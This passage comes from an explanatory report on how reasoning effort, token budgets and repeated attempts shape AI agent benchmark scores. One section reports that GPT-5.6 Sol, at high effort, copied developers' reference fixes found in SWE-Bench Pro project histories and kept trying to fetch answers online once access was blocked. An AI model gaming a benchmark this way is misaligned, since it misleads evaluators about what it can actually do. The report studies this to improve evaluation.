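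Even this stricter test leaves room for luck on hard tasks. An agent with a 25% chance of success per run has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs and a 32% chance of failing all four. Even if its ability did not change, it would therefore succeed at least once in one set of four runs and fail all four in the next about 22% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reversals occurred "at rates comparable to chance".

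There is thus no good evidence that higher effort lowers success on particular tasks, although it may on some. Showing that an agent's chance of success on one task had fallen from 80% to 60% would take about 80 runs at each effort level. Sun and colleagues also argue that a user gets one run rather than the average, but this is true at every effort level, so it is not a reason to choose a lower one.

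The DeepSWE data contain good evidence that effort helps. The researchers used them to estimate success when an agent gets a second attempt after a failure. Raising effort from low to xhigh increased the estimated two-attempt success rate from 59.6% to 79.9% for Sol, from 34.7% to 72.0% for Terra, and from 2.8% to 70.6% for Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 20 percentage points and GLM-5.2 by 9, though GLM-5.2's lower effort level was already high. These comparisons hold the number of attempts constant and use four runs per task, so they are more reliable than the single runs on Terminal-Bench.

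Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a reliable check has found a failure. In the same data, this policy raised Sol's success on the Terminal-Bench tasks compared from 83.0% to 88.6%, at 17.4% lower cost than always using xhigh. At least part of that gain comes from the policy's second attempt, which the fixed setting does not get. On DeepSWE, two attempts at the highest effort had a higher success rate than the policy for all five models. For Sol, two such attempts reached 79.9% at $6.04 per task, while the policy reached 76.8% at $3.80.

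Choosing the right effort level in advance would save more, but when Sun and colleagues asked models to pick a level from the task description alone, the models did not consistently do better than a random choice.

### Copying the answer at high effort

SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from real software projects, and in the original setup an agent can find the developers' own fix in some of the stored project histories. GPT-5.6 Sol read this reference fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh effort.

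On one task, with reasoning off, Sol used the description and the code to repair a faulty validator, in 15 calls and for $0.19. At xhigh effort, it did the same work, then searched the project's history, found the developers' fix, replaced its own file with theirs and confirmed that the two matched exactly. This took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs passed, so the score does not distinguish solving the problem from copying the solution.

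Sun and colleagues then removed the histories and blocked most internet access. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but failed. The table compares scores in the original and corrected setups. "Lowest" means low effort, except for GLM-5.2, whose lowest setting with reasoning is high.

| Model | Original, lowest to top | Corrected, lowest to top |
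|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

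The highest effort added an average of 26 points in the original setup and 8 in the corrected one. Sol's 16-point gain disappeared because its score at xhigh fell by 18 points while its score at low effort barely changed. All eight models scored lower at the highest effort in the corrected setup, and for five of them the drop was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

About two thirds of the apparent benefit of effort on this benchmark therefore seems to have come from the leak. This estimate is rough because it rests on single runs of 44 tasks. It may also be somewhat too high, because blocking the internet can prevent legitimate research as well as copying. A run that costs more than $5 counts as a failure even if its solution passes, and expensive runs are more common at high effort, so the remaining eight points may understate what the models could do with a larger budget.

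### An earlier study with weaker results

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about effort in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their Princeton-led project, HAL, runs many models through a common evaluation system. They built it because published scores were hard to compare. Researchers had previously tested four or more of the chosen models in the same scaffold on only two of HAL's nine benchmarks.

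The study covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Most benchmarks had a specialised scaffold, and three also had a general-purpose one, so the researchers could vary the model, scaffold and benchmark separately. They also used a language model to search the logs for shortcuts and faults, and discarded the results from one customer-service scaffold after the search revealed that it contained examples from the benchmark.

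Kapoor and colleagues compared two reasoning-effort settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Their abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and ties never occurred, the higher setting would still have lower accuracy in at least 21 of 36 comparisons about one time in five. The result is consistent with no overall effect and is only weak evidence that more effort lowers accuracy.

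HAL's reasoning settings were also low by current standards. Three of the four models tested for effort were older versions of Claude, run either without reasoning or with a "high" setting of only 4,096 reasoning tokens. By contrast, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at max effort writes an average of 11,400 tokens per answer on AIME 2026 and 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. The fourth model, OpenAI's o4-mini, ran at low and high effort. Comparing reasoning with no reasoning is also a poor test of how much extra reasoning helps, because an agent without reasoning may take more steps instead. HAL's result is best read as a finding about small amounts of reasoning in models from 2025.

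Checking also looks more useful in HAL's logs than in the runs that Sun and colleagues examined. In three of the benchmarks, agents that explicitly verified their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This does not show that checking caused the success, because an agent that gets stuck may never have a working solution to check.

### Diminishing returns in three scaffolds

Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reasoning effort from 25 to 100 increased its average success on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Its scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 each rose by 8.2 points, to 74.2% and 90.6%. The model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from the earlier increases in effort. Levels between 60 and 80 reached most of level 100's accuracy with less than half its tokens, while the final increase to level 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times longer and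 improved results very little.

DeepSeek also varied effort in three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, the simple research scaffold mini-SWE, and the Minimal mode of its own DeepSeek Harness. In all six combinations of scaffold and benchmark, runs became longer with every step up in effort. Success rose overall, but in most combinations it levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings. The table gives the scores at max effort and describes how the DeepSWE scores responded to effort.

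| Scaffold | DeepSWE at max | Terminal-Bench at max | Response to effort on DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% | smallest rise, few extra tokens |
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% | intermediate, up from 66.0% at effort 25 |
| DeepSeek Harness (Minimal) | 72.6% | 90.6% | lowest start, largest rise, most extra tokens |

The DeepSeek Harness score rose by more than mini-SWE's 8.2 points, so it must have started below about 64%. Reasoning effort would appear to matter little for this model on DeepSWE if an evaluator used only Claude Code, but a good deal if they used only DeepSeek Harness.

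The dips at intermediate effort levels deserve less attention. DeepSeek ran each Terminal-Bench task three times in each scaffold at max effort. With so few runs, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three points between two settings.

Kimi K3 also stopped improving with more effort on average, though not on every benchmark. Zeng and colleagues found that its average success on four agent benchmarks rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, but did not measurably improve at max. Of the extra tokens it used at max, 81% went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same, and 12% to tasks that it failed at high and solved at max. Some of these newly solved tasks would have been solved by chance on another attempt, even without the extra effort. But on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3's success rose from 52.3% at high effort to 70.5% at max, a gain of eight tasks out of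 44.

More reasoning effort can also make agents do more work without improving its quality. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on model-building tasks. Codex's token use rose from 69,600 at the lowest effort setting to 170,500 at the highest, and both agents wrote longer programs, but performance improved only on some measures.

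### When the world does not wait

In most benchmarks, nothing changes while the model reasons, so extra thinking costs money but doesn't cause missed opportunities. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tests agents in League of Legends, a fast multiplayer battle game that keeps running while the model reasons. The agent receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The 36 tasks range from buying an item to killing an opponent, and each has a limit of 100 responses and a time limit of five to 20 minutes. Two experienced players showed that all the tasks are possible.

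Three models attempted every task once at each effort level. GPT-6 Astra completed nine tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. GPT-6.1 Sol completed five, four and four, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed two, one and none. No model completed more tasks, or a larger share of the intermediate goals, at high effort than at low.

Delay is a plausible explanation for Astra's results. Its average response time rose from 7.5 seconds at low effort to 16.7 seconds at high effort, and its average number of responses per task fell from 43.9 to 27.1. In one medium-effort run, Astra took 145 seconds to respond to a screenshot of a fight. By the next screenshot, its character had died and was back at base, and an inactivity warning covered the part of the screen that Astra had chosen to click.

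But delay does not explain all of the results. GPT-6.1 Sol responded faster at high effort than at medium, yet achieved fewer intermediate goals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the fastest model and the least successful, and in one recorded run it repeatedly clicked in the wrong place. Across the three models, successes fell from 16 out of 108 at low effort to 10 at high effort, but with so few successes, the drop could be chance. Yu does not claim to have isolated the effect of delay. Pausing the game while the model reasons would test it directly.

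### Effort and task difficulty

More reasoning effort does little to raise success on tasks that an agent already solves reliably. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked eight models to build 13 pieces of industrial software from written specifications. On two of the tasks, every model's best run got full marks. More effort could not have raised those scores, so comparing effort levels on these two tasks would show no gain even if effort helped elsewhere. More effort can still raise costs on such tasks. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that each model solved at every effort level, xhigh effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort for GPT-5.6 Sol and three times as much for Claude Sonnet 5.

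A given rise in log-odds adds the most percentage points on tasks of medium difficulty. The rise in log-odds also differs between kinds of task, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results show. The last column below is calculated from the overall scores, so it is only approximate for benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks.

| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
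| MathArena Apex | 25.3% | 65.6% | 40.3 | 1.73 |
| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% | 8.2 | 0.39 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% | 8.2 | 0.72 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.6% | 90.9% | 1.3 | 0.15 |

The two coding benchmarks gained the same number of points, but the gain on Terminal-Bench was nearly twice as large in log-odds because its scores were closer to the ceiling. Even in log-odds, the gain on GPQA Diamond was less than a tenth of the gain on MathArena Apex, so the ceiling does not explain why it was so small. Long calculation may help more with competition mathematics than with science questions, where a model may lack a fact that it cannot work out by reasoning. MathArena Apex accounts for more than half of the average gain on DeepSeek's eight reasoning benchmarks. Without it, the average gain would be 4.8 points instead of 9.2.

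The effect of more reasoning effort on the hardest tasks is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna's rise from 2.8% to 70.6% on DeepSWE shows that a model that fails almost every task at low effort can solve most of them at higher effort. But in LOLPlay, no model killed an enemy champion or helped an ally kill one at any effort level. Most of these experiments group tasks by benchmark or outcome rather than by an independent measure of difficulty, such as the time a human needs, so they cannot show at what difficulty the benefit of effort starts to shrink.

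A lack of successes is also hard to interpret. If effort raised the log-odds of success on a very hard task as much as it did on MathArena Apex, a 1% chance would become about 5%. An evaluator who ran the task 20 times at high effort would still see no successes more than a third of the time.

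## How do token budgets and step limits change what an agent can solve?

Higher reasoning effort is of little use if the run ends before the agent has finished. A token budget or step limit determines when that happens. The effect of a budget can be read from a success-by-budget curve, which gives the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens:

S(t) = (number of runs that reach a correct answer within t tokens) / (total number of runs)

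Suppose an agent attempts a task five times, each with a budget of 10 million tokens. Three runs succeed, after 0.4, 1.2 and 6 million tokens. A fourth submits a wrong answer after 2 million and stops. The fifth is still working when the evaluator ends it at 10 million. The success rate is 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 2 million and 60% for 10 million. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every lower budget, provided the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit.

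Step limits and token budgets constrain an agent differently, because later steps usually use more tokens. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the scaffold resends the whole record at every call, n steps use about 1,000 × n² tokens. Fifty steps then use about 2.5 million tokens and 100 steps about 10 million, so doubling the steps takes four times the token budget. Compaction reduces this growth by keeping the record short.

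### Runs that a limit cuts off

Of the two unsuccessful runs in the example, only the one with the wrong answer is known to have failed. The run that the evaluator stopped shows only that 10 million tokens were not enough, and it might have succeeded at 11 million. Statisticians call the result of the stopped run right-censored. The same problem arises in a medical study when some patients are still alive at the end, so nobody knows how long they will live. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies this idea to agents. If T is the work a run needs and C is the limit, the evaluator observes only the smaller of the two.

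Combining runs with different token limits can understate the success rate at the higher limit if runs cut off at the lower limit count as failures. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 1 million tokens, and three succeed. Ten more have a limit of 5 million, and three succeed within the first million and two later. Counting every other run as a failure gives a success rate of 8 out of 20, or 40%, at 5 million tokens, even though seven of those runs were cut off at 1 million. The Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics corrects this by calculating the two stretches separately. By 1 million tokens, 6 of the 20 runs, or 30%, have succeeded. Of the seven runs that continued, two succeeded, so the estimate at 5 million is 30% + 70% × 2/7 = 50%. Runs that end with a wrong answer still count as failures.

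The method works only if the limit is unrelated to how well a run is going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore treats runs that reach a preset step limit as cut off, but not runs that end because the agent's output was malformed. Stopping runs that look hopeless also breaks this condition, because those runs would have succeeded less often than the rest.

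Without further assumptions, no method can show what happens beyond the largest budget tested. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) calculated how much several models gained on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, from spending more than $0.80 per attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs were limited to $0.75, so its calculated gain of zero doesn't show whether higher spending would have helped.

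### How much does a larger budget add?

The broadest test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on five benchmarks for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. It also reanalyses earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, a set of 71 short hacking challenges and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Together, the seven benchmarks covered 12 models.

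In the main experiment, every model ran at high reasoning effort in the same simple scaffold, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls and uses compaction. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its submissions were correct, and five times without. A model could submit repeatedly within a run, and the run counted as a success if any submission was correct. This is more lenient than most benchmarks, which accept one answer. A run ended when the model used up its tokens, kept submitting essentially the same answer or, with feedback, submitted a correct one.

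The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the largest tested. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
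| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small mainly because the token budget rose by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, it was larger than the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off.

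The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are imprecise because they varied widely between models and a single FrontierMath task counts for 8.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so much of the larger gain came from using the extra tokens to try again after learning that an answer was wrong.

The way runs ended shows how much an even larger budget could have added. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of runs succeeded, 31.0% ended because the model repeated its answer, and 0.3% ran out of tokens, so a larger budget could have raised the success rate to at most 69.0%. On Terminal-Bench, 65.8% succeeded and 13.2% ran out of tokens, so a larger budget could have raised the rate to at most 79.0%. These ceilings apply only to this scaffold and its stopping rules. A different scaffold might turn some of the runs that ended in repetition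 into successes, although the prompt between submissions already suggested trying a different approach.

### Why two AISI figures for coding differ

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain on the same two coding benchmarks, about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points, because the starting budgets differ. On SWE-Bench Pro, the comparison in the table starts at 16 million tokens, above the 10 million where the 25% comparison ends. On Terminal-Bench, the two comparisons overlap only between 7.3 and 10 million tokens. AISI does not specify whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. A rise from 52% to 65%, for example, is a 25% relative increase but a gain of 13 points.

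The lower starting point is more realistic for many evaluations. Terminal-Bench limits each task by time rather than tokens, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that these limits correspond to 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and measured the gain starting from the top of that range. Since most tasks have time limits near the bottom, an ordinary Terminal-Bench run probably stops well short of 7.3 million tokens. Published step limits for SWE-Bench Pro range from 50 to 250, or roughly 0.5 to 16 million tokens, and an evaluator who stops at 50 steps will miss far more than 0.3 points.

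Readers often cannot tell which limit applied. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources and found that 69% did not report a token limit, 77% did not report a time limit and 93% did not report a step limit.

More tokens help little if the agent cannot use them productively. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens for all six models. AISI argues that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and that a medical conversation provides no way to do this. McFadyen and colleagues add that their scaffold or the automatic grader may also have hidden some improvement.

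### Do newer models solve more tasks, or the same tasks with fewer tokens?

A newer model can have a higher curve for several reasons, which McFadyen and colleagues separated into three components. Reach is the share of tasks that a model "unlocks" by solving them in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve an unlocked task. Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves an unlocked task. For reach, the researchers fitted this equation on each benchmark:

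u = α + β_gen × g + β_pass × π + β_int × g × π + error

Here u is 1 if the model unlocked the task and 0 otherwise, and g is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. The task's ease, π, is the median success rate of the other models on it. Both g and π are measured from their averages, so β_gen is the difference between the newest and oldest models on a task of average difficulty. The interaction β_int measures how this difference changes with ease. A negative value means reach improved more on harder tasks.

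The equations for efficiency and reliability are similar, but efficiency is on a logarithmic scale, and a negative β_gen there means fewer tokens. The table lists β_gen and β_int for each component, rounded to two decimals. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Reach: β_gen | Reach: β_int | Efficiency: β_gen | Efficiency: β_int | Reliability: β_gen | Reliability: β_int |
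|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking challenges | +0.49* | −0.76* | −0.60* | +0.77* | +0.22* | −0.98* |
| Terminal-Bench | +0.25* | −0.38* | −0.17* | −0.35 | +0.15* | −0.44 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.04* | −0.04 | −0.09* | −0.43 | +0.10* | −0.14 |
| FrontierMath | +0.63* | −0.78* | −0.17 | +1.32 | +0.61* | −1.42* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.19* | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.36 | +0.22* | −0.19 |
| HealthBench | +0.10* | +0.05 | −0.29* | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.20* |

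On Terminal-Bench, the newest model was about 25 percentage points more likely than the oldest to unlock a task of average difficulty. The predicted advantage rises to 44 points (0.25 + 0.38 × 0.5) on tasks where the other models' success rate was 50 points below average, and falls to 17 points on tasks where it was 20 points above average.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four, with the newest model using about 75% fewer output tokens than the oldest on the hacking challenges, 33% fewer on Terminal-Bench and 19% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. The savings remained when the researchers included only tasks that every model had unlocked. Without that restriction, the comparisons could be unfair to newer models, because they also solve harder tasks that take more tokens. The interactions for efficiency were much less stable, and the one for Terminal-Bench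 changed sign.

As in METR's data, a general rise in ability could produce similar negative interactions for reach, so the interactions do not show that newer models have a special strength on hard tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues also argue that tests with a fixed budget will increasingly understate what newer models can do. Their evidence supports this on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, but the other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. Except for the hacking challenges, each trend is based on only six models.

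### Why limits cut off long tasks first

Tasks that take people longer tend to take agents more tokens. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent needed, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking challenges. The number of tokens rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that took people twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

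Suppose a one-hour task takes an agent 1 million tokens. The table shows what longer and shorter tasks would take.

| Human time | Tokens needed, power 0.7 | Tokens needed, power 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.4M | 0.25M |
| 1 hour | 1M | 1M |
| 4 hours | 2.6M | 4M |
| 16 hours | 7.0M | 16M |

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the agent can finish the two shorter tasks but neither of the longer ones. The budget therefore limits its measured time horizon to between one and four hours, even if the model could solve all four tasks with 16 million tokens.

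The true relationship may be steeper than AISI's estimate, because the data include only tasks that some agent solved and so leave out long tasks that needed more tokens than anyone allowed. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which is too loose for setting a budget. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so if tokens rose in proportion to task length (a power of 1.0), a week's work would reach a billion tokens only if the one-minute task took over 400,000 rather than thousands.

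### A time horizon depends on the budget

AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon for hacking tasks at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. An earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also found that evaluators need large token budgets to measure what recent models can do.

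Progress also appeared faster with the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

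With a token budget 20 times as large, the models' horizon rose about sevenfold, from two hours to 14. Under AISI's estimated relationship, it would have risen at least 20-fold if tokens had been the only obstacle. Longer tasks therefore seem to be harder for other reasons too, although the estimates are too rough to determine how much each factor matters.

The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain because, as AISI notes, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. This is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon, unless the two-hour figure comes from a trend line fitted to many models. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that time horizons became "impossible to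 calculate". The direction of the change is well supported, but the 14-hour and 60% figures both depend heavily on how AISI fitted a small number of failures.

The Last Ones gives more direct evidence because it needs no fitted horizon. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours for the whole attack, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that progress through simulated attacks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, without levelling off. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, two of five models levelled off. Mythos Preview stopped improving at a high level, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped at a low level, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it.

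Kassianik and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger budget depends on the model and the kind of security work. On Cybench, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 55.6% to 74.4%. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had already solved 91.5% of the challenges for less than $0.80. On a defensive benchmark, in which agents search security logs to reconstruct an attack, Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 0.9 points when its limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance.

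Defensive work may benefit less from a larger budget, but this defensive benchmark is weak evidence of that. Its questions and answers are public, and a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need a large budget to find it. Opus 4.8 scored 50% without any access to the logs. GPT-5.5 also gained more on this benchmark (6.9 points) than on Cybench.

### Can shorter runs predict longer ones?

Large budgets are expensive, so evaluators would like to predict their results from cheaper runs. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, tested this with running time instead of tokens. Five models attempted 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, with three 12-hour runs per task. The average of the best scores reached so far followed an S-shaped curve:

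S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β determines how sharply the curve rises. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 2 hours and β = 1, the score would be 30 after two hours, 45 after six and 51 after 12. Another 12 hours would add only four points.

A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error of less than one point. This is useful for planning, but it is an easy test because the prediction covers less than a doubling of time, and an average of best-so-far scores over 134 tasks cannot fall and rarely jumps. Individual tasks progressed much less regularly, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Several other S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, and such curves can give very different predictions far beyond the data. The result therefore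 does not justify predicting a 50-million-token score from 2.5-million-token runs.

### Cutting a run short and telling an agent its limit

Kassianik and colleagues calculated their $0.80 scores after the runs, by counting only the successes that cost less than that. The agents were not told of any spending limit. An agent told its limit might behave differently, for example by skipping checks or submitting a partial solution before reaching it, so its score could be above or below the curve.

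*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the two effects separately in 5,835 runs. In the main part, a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, attempted 136 program-repair tasks, with four runs per task in each condition. The limit was 1,532 tokens. As a placebo, one group received a sentence about the evaluation that didn't mention the budget, in place of the budget message.

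| Condition | Tasks repaired | Mean tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Limit enforced, no message | 53.5% | 630 |
| Limit enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the limit lowered success by 20 points. A message stating the limit seemed to recover 4.4 of those points, but an unrelated sentence, used as a placebo, recovered 7.2. The difference between the message and the placebo was −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7), so the message had no detectable benefit. Without the placebo, the researchers would probably have concluded that it helped.

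For short tasks like these, cutting runs off after they finish is probably a fair substitute for enforcing a stated limit. With 1,532 tokens, the model could make only a few attempts at a repair, so there was little to plan. The result may not carry over to stronger models on long tasks, where an agent can plan more.

An agent also has to judge how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, at each step, upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general strength and budget awareness. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into a cheap program that could process a large workload. Some improved substantially when allowed to continue past the limit, but they still fell short of the underlying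 model's own performance on the workload. A larger budget could not have helped one agent, which wrongly concluded that a workload of millions of items contained 49 and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a new benchmark task that a given target model should solve in one to four of six attempts. The agent knows its time limit and can check how much time remains. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, and its score rose on all three groups of tasks. The extra time is a plausible cause, because the agent can learn how hard its draft is only by running the target model on it, and 45 minutes leaves little time to do that and revise.

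But the 180-minute runs also used maximum reasoning effort, while the 45-minute runs used the default, so the near-tripling of the score is the combined effect of time and effort. Luo and colleagues draw a conclusion only about the direction of that effect. Running Kimi K3 for 45 minutes at maximum effort would help to separate the two. The longer runs were also no more cost-efficient, at $12.62 per usable task compared with $11.88 in the shorter ones.

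### Do long runs cause failure?

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two benchmarks and found that failed runs had between 12.6% and 82.5% more steps. Hard tasks make runs longer and failure more likely, so failed runs would tend to be longer even if extra steps always helped. The difference in length therefore doesn't show that agents lose their way in long runs, or that an evaluator could lower the step limit with little harm.

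Comparing the average lengths of failed and successful runs across tasks can be misleading. For example, an agent might attempt an easy task and a hard task ten times each. On the easy task it succeeds nine times, taking 10 steps when it succeeds and 8 when it fails. On the hard task it succeeds once, taking 50 steps when it succeeds and 40 when it fails. Failed runs are shorter on each task, but across both tasks they average about 37 steps and successful runs average 14, because most of the failures come from the hard task.

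Real data show a similar reversal. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Longer runs were associated with failure overall, but with success when different agents were compared on the same task. This does not show that longer runs cause success, because stronger agents may simply check their work more. Stopping rules can also alter the pattern. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of four benchmarks. The fourth benchmark ends a round as soon as the model produces something other than a tool call, which cuts many failed runs short.

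Token use is just as poor a guide when comparing models. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used about 2.7 times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored less than half as high. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. These figures do not show that GLM-5.3 would do better with fewer tokens. Agents that used many tokens on small circuits had less of their token budget left to extend their work on large ones, so a lower limit could have reduced their scores further. To learn how a limit affects scores, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same tasks under different limits.

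## What do repeated attempts add to a score?

An evaluator who allots 10 million tokens to a task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten. Either way, the agent may get more than one chance to answer, and a score based on its best answer will usually be higher than one based on its first.

An agent can get extra chances in several ways. It can attempt the task several times separately, learning nothing from its earlier failures. It can submit several answers during one run, with or without feedback on whether they are correct. A scaffold can also produce several candidate answers and submit only one, chosen by running tests, taking a majority vote or asking a model to judge.

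A scaffold that picks its own candidate needs no outside signal, and its score is an ordinary pass@1 for an agent that uses more compute. A score that counts any success among several attempts or submissions relies on the benchmark's grader to identify the correct answer. If an agent repairs the date-handling library from the earlier example once in ten attempts, the hidden tests will show which repair works, but the library's owner doesn't have those tests and might install any of the ten.

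### From one attempt to k attempts

If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 20%, pass@5 is 67% and pass@10 is 89%. A stricter measure, often written pass^k, is the chance, p^k, that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

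Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which *Bank-World* (2026) states explicitly for the stricter measure. An agent that changes a database in one attempt could make the next attempt easier or harder. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) therefore resets the task's records before every attempt.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n runs, of which c succeeded:

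estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

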